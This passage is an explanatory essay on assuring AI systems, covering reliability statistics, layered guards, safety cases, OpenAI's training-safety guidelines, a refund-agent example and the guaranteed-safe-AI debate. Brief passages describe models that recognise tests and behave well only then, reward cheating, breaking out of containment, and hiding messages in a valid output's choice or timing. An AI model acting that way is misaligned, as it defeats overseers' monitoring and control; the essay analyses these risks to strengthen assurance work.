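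Finally, the agent must not change. A developer who finds a failure, corrects it and tests only that case again cannot count the earlier successes towards the new version. If the developer leaves the agent unchanged, one failure in 3,000 tests raises the 95% limit from 0.1% to about 0.16%.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

The calculation above adds a 95% confidence limit to a probability, which is convenient but not strictly correct. The confidence limit describes how the test would turn out at a given failure rate, not the probability of failure on the next request. To calculate that probability, an assessor has to combine the test results with a prior, which describes what they believed before the tests.

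A common choice is a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After n failure-free tests, the probability of failure on the next use is then 1/(n + 2), or about 0.033% for n = 3,000. But few assessors believe that a failure rate of 90% is as likely as one of 1%, and a different prior can give a different answer.

Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial prior. The assessor states the beliefs they can defend, then calculates the worst result consistent with them. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) develops this approach for experts who are not certain of their claims about a system's failure rate.

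Suppose the assessor's only belief before the tests is that there is at least a probability θ that the agent never fails on free text. If it does fail, its failure rate r could be anything. A high rate would probably have caused a failure in the tests, and a very low rate does little harm. The worst case lies in between. After n failure-free tests, the probability of failure on the next use is at most

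((1 − θ)/θ) · r · (1 − r)ⁿ,

with r chosen to make the result as large as possible, which is 1/(n + 1). For 3,000 tests and θ = 50%, the bound is about 0.012%. If θ is only 10%, it is about 0.11%. The assessor still has to justify θ, but one number is easier to justify than a complete prior.

A similar calculation shows the value of a weaker claim held with more confidence. Strigini (2025), in slides for a workshop on dependable computing, calls the weaker claim a backup claim. In his example, someone who claims a probability of failure of 10⁻⁷ might still be able to support a claim of 10⁻⁴ if the first claim were wrong.

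Suppose the assessor is 99% confident in the first figure and 99.99% confident in the second. With only the first claim, the worst case is that the system always fails if the claim is wrong, which gives a total of about 1%. With both claims, the total is

0.99 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.0099 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.0001 × 1,

or about 0.01%. Evidence for the weaker claim would be superfluous if the first were certain, but Strigini argues that regulators are right to want it.

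For the refund agent, an accountant could review a random sample of all decisions, including those on forms, and judge them by what the company intended. If all 3,000 decisions in a sample are right, the company has 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of all decisions are wrong, even if the written rules contain a mistake. This limit is lower than the total of 1.01% from the proofs and free-text tests. Independently reviewing outcomes is therefore worthwhile even for requests that a proof already covers.

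### A layer that may be perfect

Multiplying two layers' failure rates is unsafe because the same inputs may be difficult for both. Littlewood and Rushby found that a similar multiplication is valid when one layer is reliable and the other is simple enough that it might never fail.

The idea came from Littlewood's work in the early 1990s on the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant. The plant has a primary and a secondary system, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody thought it plausible that such complex software was free of faults. The primary system's probability of failure on demand had to be at most 1 in 1,000. The secondary system is much simpler and does not depend on software.

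Call the complex layer A and the simple layer B. Layer B is perfect if it never has a critical failure, however long it runs. Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that B is imperfect. The combined system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect, and the probability of this is at most

p_A · p_B.

To see why, imagine 100 versions of B from the same development process, 99 of them perfect. Layer A fails on 1 demand in 1,000. The system never fails with a perfect version of B, and with the imperfect one it fails on at most 1 demand in 1,000, even if B fails every time A does. The average failure rate over all 100 versions is therefore at most 1 in 100,000.

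Difficult inputs do not affect this result, because B's perfection does not vary between inputs. If B is perfect, it handles every input.

Perfection requires more than a valid proof, so p_B must include the chance of a mistake in the specification, in the proof or in the parts of B that the proof leaves out. Littlewood and Rushby consider values from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 credible, but note that nobody has experience assessing such probabilities.

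The multiplication is valid if both probabilities are known, but in practice an assessor has to estimate them, and one estimate may affect the other. For example, an assessor who sees A fail in tests may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements, and so trust B less as well.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the developers misunderstood the requirements. If they did, A fails on 1% of demands and B has a 20% chance of being imperfect. Otherwise, neither layer ever fails. On average, A fails on 0.5% of demands and B has a 10% chance of being imperfect. Multiplying these averages gives 0.05%, but the correct figure is twice as high, at 50% × 1% × 20% = 0.1%.

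Littlewood and Rushby handle this by adding a probability C that some common fault makes both layers fail on every demand. The bound then becomes approximately

C + P_A · P_B,

where P_A and P_B are the assessor's estimates. With C = 10⁻⁵, P_A = 10⁻³ and P_B = 10⁻², the total is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. If A and B each improved to 10⁻⁴, their product would fall to 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be about 10⁻⁵ because of C. British assessors often refuse to accept any claim below about 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, whatever the evidence, because some doubt about shared causes always remains.

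A shared cause can disable both a system and its backup, as happened on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in 2005. Two of its engines stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the one judged healthier was in charge, but a fault kept its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device detected the low fuel level, but the warning system ignored it unless both computers had failed. The same mistake in judging a computer's health therefore disabled both the pumps and the warning. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam.

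*Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) continues this work on systems with a possibly perfect layer. Littlewood and Rushby summarise one of its results as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". The result does not require the assessor's beliefs to be independent. If the assessor is 95% confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that p_B is below 10⁻⁴, they can be at least 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸. The remaining 15% doubt places no limit on how high the failure probability might be, so the result does not justify using 10⁻⁸ as the probability of failure.

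For AI, the method suits a complex model with a short, verified program that can block its actions. It also helps against attackers, who may find inputs that defeat the model every time, raising p_A to 1, but cannot make a perfect guard fail. If p_B is 1% and C is small, an attacker has about a 1% chance of facing a system that can be defeated. This holds only if "perfect" covers inputs chosen by an attacker as well as those that arise in normal use.

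A second layer adds its own false alarms, so Littlewood and Rushby also include the losses from unnecessary interventions when they calculate a system's total risk.

### Two-legged arguments

A developer can also support the same claim with two different arguments, which together are called a two-legged argument. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) gives an example with one leg based on tests and the other on proof. If the tests resemble real use, 4,603 tests without a failure give 99% confidence that the system fails on fewer than 1 demand in 1,000. The proof shows that the software has no faults, if its specification is right.

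If the tests leave 1% doubt and there is also a 1% chance that the assumptions behind them are false, the total doubt is about 2%. More tests can reduce only the first 1%. A proof may help because it does not depend on how well the tests resemble real use.

If two legs of an argument each give 90% confidence and are independent, together they give 99%. Bloomfield and Littlewood think such independence is unlikely in practice. They mention a study of measurements of constants such as the speed of light, in which physicists were overconfident for more than a century even though many different people made and checked the measurements.

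Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, calculate how much a second leg adds. Their model includes the system's failure rate and whether the specification and the test oracle are right. To be cautious, they assume that every system passes verification if the specification is wrong and passes testing if the oracle is wrong.

In one example, the claim is again that the system fails on at most 1 demand in 1,000. The doubt is 12% after either successful verification or 4,602 failure-free tests, and 4.5% after both. If the legs were independent, the doubt after both would be about 1.4%.

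The improvement to 4.5% depends on an odd assumption. Littlewood and Wright's probabilities give the oracle a 71% chance of being right if the specification is wrong, but only a 38% chance if the specification is right. They describe this relationship as positive, and elsewhere they expect doubts about the two to go together, but these numbers make it negative. With a positive relationship of the same strength, their formula gives a doubt of about 9%, so the second leg removes only about a quarter of the doubt instead of almost two thirds.

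Littlewood and Wright also found that favourable evidence can reduce confidence. In one case, an expert's confidence in the claim falls from 99.6% before any tests to 66.8% after 17,921 tests without a failure.

The expert in this example expects a failure about once in 2,500 demands, so 17,921 tests should reveal about seven. When the tests reveal none, the expert suspects that the oracle is missing failures and raises the probability that it is wrong from 0.6% to 47%. The expert also believes that when the oracle is wrong, the specification usually is too, and that a system built to a wrong specification is less reliable, so the expert's confidence in the system also falls.

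Adding a second leg can have a similar effect. The table gives another of their examples.

| Evidence | Confidence in the claim | Chance that the specification is wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 80.0% | 0.03% |
| Successful verification | 96.6% | 3.9% |
| 10,006 failure-free tests | 99.96% | 0.04% |
| Both | 96.7% | 3.7% |

The expert thinks there is less than a 1% chance that the system is perfect, and that an imperfect system would almost never pass verification against a correct specification. If the system passes, a wrong specification is therefore a plausible explanation. Passing verification still raises confidence when it is the only evidence, but it lowers the very high confidence that the tests had produced.

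Littlewood and Wright found these cases by searching for numbers that produce the effect, and they do not claim that real experts hold such beliefs. Their cautious assumptions about wrong specifications and oracles probably make the effect stronger. They also prove that failure-free tests cannot reduce confidence that a system is perfect. A developer can remove much of the suspicion by planting known failures in the tests. If the oracle detects them all, a long run of successes is more likely to mean that the system works.

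*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies a quantitative assessment to part of a safety case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. It concludes that high confidence would be very difficult to reach, especially for claims that require judgements about the future. The argument it examines needs several independent claims to all be true. With ten such claims at 95% confidence each, confidence in the whole argument would be only about 60%. If the claims were not independent, the guaranteed minimum would be 50%. The paper suggests that several different arguments for the same claim might help, but Littlewood and Wright's results show that the gain depends on whether the same doubts apply to those arguments.

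### Very low failure rates

Some systems need failure rates far below 1 in 1,000. The number of failure-free tests required for 95% confidence is about three divided by the target rate.

| Target failure rate | Failure-free tests | Time at one test per second |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 50 minutes |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 35 days |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 95 years |

Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability that life-critical software needs, because this would take an exorbitant amount of testing. Reliability growth models, which predict future failures from how failures become rarer as developers fix faults, do not solve the problem. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Littlewood and Strigini also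 recognised this limit in 1993, and the safety standard IEC 61508 acknowledges that statistical tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability. Littlewood describes the reliability levels that science can justify as "relatively modest" in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*. Littlewood and Rushby put the practical limit of random testing at about 1 failure in 10,000 demands.

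Time is less of an obstacle for AI software that needs no physical equipment. A developer who runs 1,000 copies at once could complete 3 billion tests in 35 days. But the tests would have to resemble real use extremely closely. If the tests leave out a kind of request that makes up 1 in 10,000 real requests, the system could fail on all such requests, and no number of tests would show that its failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. An oracle that cannot detect one kind of failure will also miss it in all 3 billion tests.

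Proofs reduce the number of tests needed. If they cover 99.9% of use, a developer can use 30,000 failure-free tests of the remainder to limit its contribution to the overall failure rate to 1 in 10 million. But to claim that rate for the whole system, the developer would also need to show that the chance of a false shared assumption is at most about 1 in 10 million. This is a hundred times stricter than the limit of 1 in 100,000 that British nuclear guidance recommends for claims about common-cause faults.

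## Deciding whether the assurance is adequate

Even when the remaining risk is known, whether a system is safe enough depends on how much harm a failure does, how often people use the system, and how much risk the people responsible will tolerate. An error rate of 1 in 10,000 may be fine for a program that suggests films but unacceptable for one that sets insulin doses.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk. Someone still has to decide which risks are unacceptable, preferably before seeing the evidence, because they may otherwise be tempted to choose a standard the system already meets. Commercial aviation adopted numerical standards for acceptable risk decades ago.

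### How aviation sets a target

Regulators worked out the target for large aircraft from the accident record. Serious accidents had happened about once per million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems had caused about a tenth of them. New aircraft had to do no worse, so all such faults together could cause at most one serious accident per ten million hours. The regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could destroy it and gave each an equal share of that limit, or one in a billion per hour. Less harmful failures have looser targets.

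| Worst effect of a failure | Target per flight hour | Software level | Objectives in DO-178C |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Catastrophic, usually the loss of the aircraft | Below 1 in a billion | A | 71 |
| Hazardous, such as a few deaths or serious injuries | Below 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | Below 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Minor | Below 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
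| None | None | E | 0 |

No practical amount of testing could show that software meets these rates. The main standard for aircraft software, DO-178C (2011), instead requires more evidence of careful development when a failure would do more harm. At Level A, for example, developers have to trace every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and the tests have to exercise every condition in the program's decisions.

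The supplement DO-333 lets developers meet some objectives with a proof instead of a review or a test. They have to write the property in a notation with an exact mathematical meaning, justify that the method is sound, and state and justify their assumptions. If the proof is about source code, they also need evidence that the compiled program behaves the same way. Airbus has used proofs instead of some unit tests for A380 software.

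A proof counts only toward the objectives it addresses. Developers still have to test the software on the real hardware and look for code that no requirement calls for, because a proof that all the requirements hold would not reveal such code. A reviewer of an AI system can likewise list what the developer has to show and mark which items each proof settles.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

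Guards and other conventional programs around an AI model can meet DO-178C, the aviation software standard, but a language model cannot, because nobody writes requirements for its individual weights. A reviewer can't expect an explanation of why a particular weight exists, as they could for a line of braking code.

Aircraft software also changes slowly. Zhao (2026), in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, points out that AI developers may release new models weekly or even daily, while certification based on documents can take years. Zhao proposes having software assemble the evidence. Each result becomes a machine-readable record with a digital fingerprint of the model tested, so that nobody can mistake evidence about an old version for evidence about a new one. A prototype blocks any release that does not meet a stated policy.

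The rules for combining evidence matter more when the process is automated, because no person looks at each result. Zhao's example of a conservative rule gives a vote between two models the lower of their robustness scores, so 0.8 and 0.6 become 0.6. That score is too high if an answer needs both votes, because models that are right on 80% and 60% of attacked images may both be right on only 40% of them.

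A target per flight hour also assumes that failures arise by chance and that each one destroys at most one or two aircraft. With AI, an attacker can cause failures deliberately, and thousands of copies of a model can make the same mistake on the same day.

AI developers have no agreed target either. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to "sufficiently minimize" the risks of a highly capable model before deployment, which reviewers could interpret very differently. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that a safety case should ideally bound the probability of catastrophe, although a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety is probably infeasible. Regulators could base aviation's target on past accidents, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes.

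### Claims, evidence and recorded doubts

When no standard lists the necessary steps, the developer has to argue that the system is safe. British nuclear regulation adopted safety cases, which are assurance cases about safety, in 1965 after a fire at the Windscale reactor. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how other industries adopted them after their own disasters. The regulator sets the goal, and the operator chooses how to reach it and argues that this is enough.

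Habli and colleagues favour safety cases but acknowledge there is little robust evidence that they work. Industries adopted them mainly because they seemed sensible. A safety case can also become a bureaucratic exercise, as the review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in Afghanistan showed.

Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) presents a method of the same name for making such arguments easier to check. A developer builds the argument from only five kinds of step. The table applies each to the infusion pump.

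| Step | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Makes a vague claim exact | "The dose is safe" becomes "the dose is at most 5" |
| Decomposition | Splits a claim into parts | One claim covers heart rates from 40 to 120, another covers 100 to 180 |
| Substitution | Replaces a claim with one about something equivalent | A claim about the network in the pump becomes one about the file that the verifier checked |
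| Calculation | Derives one value from others | A requested dose of at most 5 and a motor error of at most 10% give a delivered dose of at most 5.5 |
| Evidence incorporation | Connects a claim to evidence | The verifier's certificate supports the claim for heart rates from 40 to 120 |

Decomposing a claim is valid only if the parts cover the whole claim, and substituting one thing for another is valid only if the two are equivalent in the way that matters to the claim.

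A recorded reason to doubt a step is called a defeater. In the pump's case, one defeater is that the file in the pump may be older than the one the verifier checked. The developer can answer it by having the pump compare the file's fingerprint with the certificate at start-up. The finished case includes both the defeater and the answer, so the next reviewer can judge whether the answer is good enough.

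According to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), a single score cannot express confidence in an assurance case. Reviewers should consider how strongly the evidence supports the claim, how thoroughly people have searched for defeaters, and which doubts remain. Evidence is strong if it would be unlikely when the claim is false. For example, passing a test is weak evidence that a pump works if 95% of faulty pumps would also pass.

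Some of the remaining doubts concern the world outside the case. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* puts these in a separate category and suggests monitoring them while the system is in use. For the pump, one such doubt might be that another hospital will use it for different kinds of patients.

The final judgement is often qualitative. In *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), reviewers work through the defeaters (reasons to doubt the argument) until none seems significant, and may then describe their confidence as "adequate". This is reasonable when any number would be a guess, but the verdict depends heavily on who searched for defeaters and how thoroughly.

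*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives an example case with a table of defeaters, some of them still open. One is that an AI system might act faster than its overseers can respond, which the table rates "High" and marks "Acknowledged, unresolved". The paper argues that open defeaters need not make the case fail, because the case also relies on other safeguards. A reviewer should then check whether those safeguards work without a quick human response, since the same doubt applies to any that don't.

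Habli and colleagues want an AI safety case to cover more than the model. Their framework has four connected arguments:

1. The ethics argument weighs safety against other values, such as fairness and privacy.
2. The system argument covers hazards and controls in the whole system, including human oversight.
3. One model argument covers models trained for a specific purpose, including their training data.
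4. Another model argument covers general-purpose models and their dangerous capabilities.

One objection is that safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, often assess capabilities without reference to a particular deployment. This matters for partial guarantees because the risk they leave uncovered depends on which situations arise in use.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training

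OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In these runs, a model attempts tasks and training favours the behaviour that scores well. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star" because it is hard to be as rigorous about AI as about aviation or nuclear power.

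The table describes the three components of the technical part, based on The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* and Bu Shuqing's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI publishes safety guidelines for AI training").

| Component | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| Alignment training | Repair tasks that reward cheating, penalise attempts to exploit the test environment, and track whether models recognise that they are being tested |
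| Containment | Strengthen the isolated environment, have models from the training run try to break out of it, and keep records that nobody can alter |
| Monitoring | Detect known kinds of misbehaviour and pause the run automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time |

The components can share a weakness. A model that recognises tests could behave well during alignment checks and also hold back when testers ask it to escape. Evidence about whether the model recognises tests therefore affects how much a reviewer can rely on both results.

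Bu reports that the guidelines also require a dissent report, whose author looks for flaws in the case and makes a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to answer it. Senior leaders then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. If a new problem, such as a security hole, might invalidate the case, the company has to activate its plan for pausing all affected runs.

A dissent report is useful because it gives someone the job of finding defeaters, which the team that wants to continue has a reason to overlook. But everyone with a veto works for the company. The Indian Express notes that the guidelines also apply only to reinforcement learning, not to deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes safety reviews for later stages as well. The company relies more on isolation and monitoring during training, and more on alignment and system-level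 controls as models gain access to the outside world.

In November 2026 OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside assessors, whose work is meant to complement its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will assess claims such as "training did not incentivize subversion". In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but Apollo may explain how the removal affects its conclusions.

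### A refund agent, step by step

An online clothes shop uses a language-model agent to decide refund claims. Customers submit each claim on a form with an order number, a list of items and one of six reasons, but no free text. The agent can make at most 20 tool calls per claim, to look up orders and deliveries or to request a payment.

Every payment request goes to a short program called the checker. It adds the requested amount to what the shop has already refunded for that order, and refuses the payment if the total is more than £50. A verifier has proved that it does this correctly. Only the checker has the password to the refund account. The shop puts £25,000 into that account each morning.

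| Guarantee | Scope | What it leaves out | What it shares with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker on amounts | Every payment request, over any number of claims | Whether the customer deserves the refund | The order database, and the program that passes on tool calls |
| Fixed form | Every claim that customers submit | False answers, and misleading text in the records that the agent reads | The order database |
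| Limit of 20 tool calls | One run of the agent | What each call does, and what happens over many runs | The program that passes on tool calls |

The shop first claims that the agent never pays above the limit. The reviewer restates this precisely as "no order ever receives more than £50 in refunds". Checking each payment separately would not be enough, because the agent could make several payments for the same order. This checker keeps a running total, so "at most £50 so far" is an invariant, and the claim doesn't depend on how the agent behaves, on the form or on the limit of 20 calls.

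The reviewer then looks for defeaters.

| Doubt | Answer | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs handle the same order at once, and both find a total of £0 | The checker locks the order's record until it has updated the total, and the proof covers this | Resolved |
| The bank receives the same request twice and pays twice | Each request has a unique number, and the bank rejects repeats | Resolved, if the bank's system works as described |
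| The agent reaches the refund account without the checker | Testers tried to pay from the agent's environment and failed | Reduced, since there may be routes they did not try |
| An employee raises the limit by mistake | The shop compares bank payments with orders every evening and stops refunds if they disagree | Remains, but a mistake can last only a day |

The checker covers every payment request, so the bound on the total risk depends only on how likely the assumptions are to fail. Suppose the reviewer estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance that at least one fails during a year. The evening comparison and the account balance limit the loss to £25,000, so the expected loss is at most £25 a year. The reviewer accepts the claim, with its assumptions, for this use. If the account held £25 million, the same evidence might not be enough.

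The reviewer rejects the shop's second claim, that the agent never pays a fraudulent claim. Two customers order the same coat, and both report that the parcel arrived empty, but one is lying. If their forms, order histories and delivery records are the same, any agent would receive the same information about both and could not reliably pay the honest customer and refuse the other. To guarantee that it never pays such a fraud, the shop would have to refuse all claims of this kind, which would be unfair to honest customers.

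The shop can offer a weaker assurance based on measurement. Suppose investigators find 30 frauds in a random sample of 3,000 paid claims. With 95% confidence, at most about 1.4% of paid claims are fraudulent. If the shop pays 500 claims a day, that is about seven frauds, and the checker limits the loss from each to £50. Fraud then costs at most about £350 a day on average, and the reviewer can accept the assurance if the shop is willing to lose that much. The shop has to keep auditing because fraudsters learn which stories work. If the investigators miss some frauds, the true rate is higher than the measured one.

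The verdicts differ because the checker receives the amount of every payment before it is made, but the system has no way to detect whether a customer is lying. A record of the parcel's weight just before delivery might provide that information, but another proof or a more capable model would not.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the proposal that Großmann criticises. It describes a similar arrangement for far more capable systems, in which the verifier uses the world model to check the AI's outputs against the specification before they take effect. Andrew Dickson criticised such plans in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) replies to Dickson and other critics.

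Dickson's main objection is that proving something about a model of the world does not prove it about the world itself. Engineers could guarantee that the Perseverance Mars lander's onboard software would run as designed, but not that the landing would succeed. Dickson adds that predicting the physical world requires very detailed data about its starting state.

Ammann answers that a world model has to be sound but doesn't have to be exact. For example, a model may specify only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees. If that is always true, a proof can rely on it without the exact temperature or a complete starting state. Her practical example is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The contact between ball and rubber was hard to model, but three added springs imitated it well enough for the robot to beat most human players.

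The reply is right about exactness, but the robot example is not evidence that anyone can build a sound model of a complicated physical process. Ammann acknowledges that the springs have no certified error bound. She suggests monitoring the system and switching to a backup controller when observations depart from the model. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, another critic, replied that monitoring would be pointless if there were a guarantee. This objection is weaker, because the guarantee holds only if the model is right, and monitoring can detect when it is wrong.

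The two sides also disagree about machines that make DNA. Dickson argues that nobody should expect a provably safe one, because predicting how dangerous a virus is would require simulating the whole body. Ammann would instead check whether any of the virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell, and accept that this also rules out some useful gene therapies. But the check is only as reliable as the model of how proteins interact. In a comment on Ammann's post, Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the 2024 proposal, suggests that the machine make only sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board. This is much easier to prove, but safety then depends on the board's judgement.

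Critics also doubt that anyone can write an adequate specification, because "harm" has no exact definition and an open environment produces situations nobody foresaw. Ammann replies that a specification can be narrow, stating only which conditions a particular system must avoid rather than everything people value, and that anyone can inspect it. She concedes that the approach does not suit chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people do. By this standard, it suits the refund limit but not fraud.

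Hatfield-Dodds finds the concession frustrating because, in his view, advocates discuss well-understood, closed domains when asked whether the approach is feasible, but powerful general AI when asked why it matters. The complaint is partly justified, because a guarantee about a power grid's controller does not cover a general assistant. Ammann answers that many narrow guarantees, for example on critical software and infrastructure, would reduce the damage that a hostile person or AI system could do. This is a reason to work on the approach even if it never makes a general assistant safe.

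A very capable AI might also hide a message to people in an output that meets the specification. Ammann suggests proving that the output is the only correct answer. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. But many useful tasks have more than one correct answer. If 1,024 delivery schedules meet the specification, the choice among them can convey 10 bits. One commenter adds that the time an AI takes to answer could also carry information.

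The third objection concerns scale. Formal verification has required a lot of skilled work even for fairly simple systems, and Dickson expects guarantees to cover short periods at best. Ammann replies that a short guarantee can be enough if a simple backup controller can always recover, as in the guarded systems described earlier. She agrees that reasoning about the weights of a large model is intractable, and explains that the proposal is to verify the outputs instead.

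Ammann expects AI to reduce the work by helping to write models, specifications and proofs. She cites a rise in scores from 26% to 63% within a year on miniF2F, a benchmark of mathematical problems for automated provers. But the benchmark's problems are already stated in formal language, so the rise is evidence only about proving. Dickson had predicted progress in proving and argued that modelling and specification are harder.

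Formal methods have produced substantial verified programs, such as seL4, the core of an operating system. In early 2025, there was much less evidence for guaranteed safe AI. Hatfield-Dodds called it "vaporware" and said he would love to see a demonstration. A commenter who considered the word unfair agreed that there were no compelling demonstrations yet, but expected projects funded by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) to serve as tests. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme pays researchers to develop a language for world models that can express several kinds of uncertainty. The programme does not appear to have published a demonstration of an advanced AI system operating in the physical world under such a guarantee.

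Soteria, the system described earlier that checks agents' plans, may be the closest demonstration in software. Its tool contracts serve as a simple world model and its rules as a specification. Its results support the proponents' view that the architecture can work with current language models, but the mistakes in its rules are the kind of difficulty Dickson predicted.
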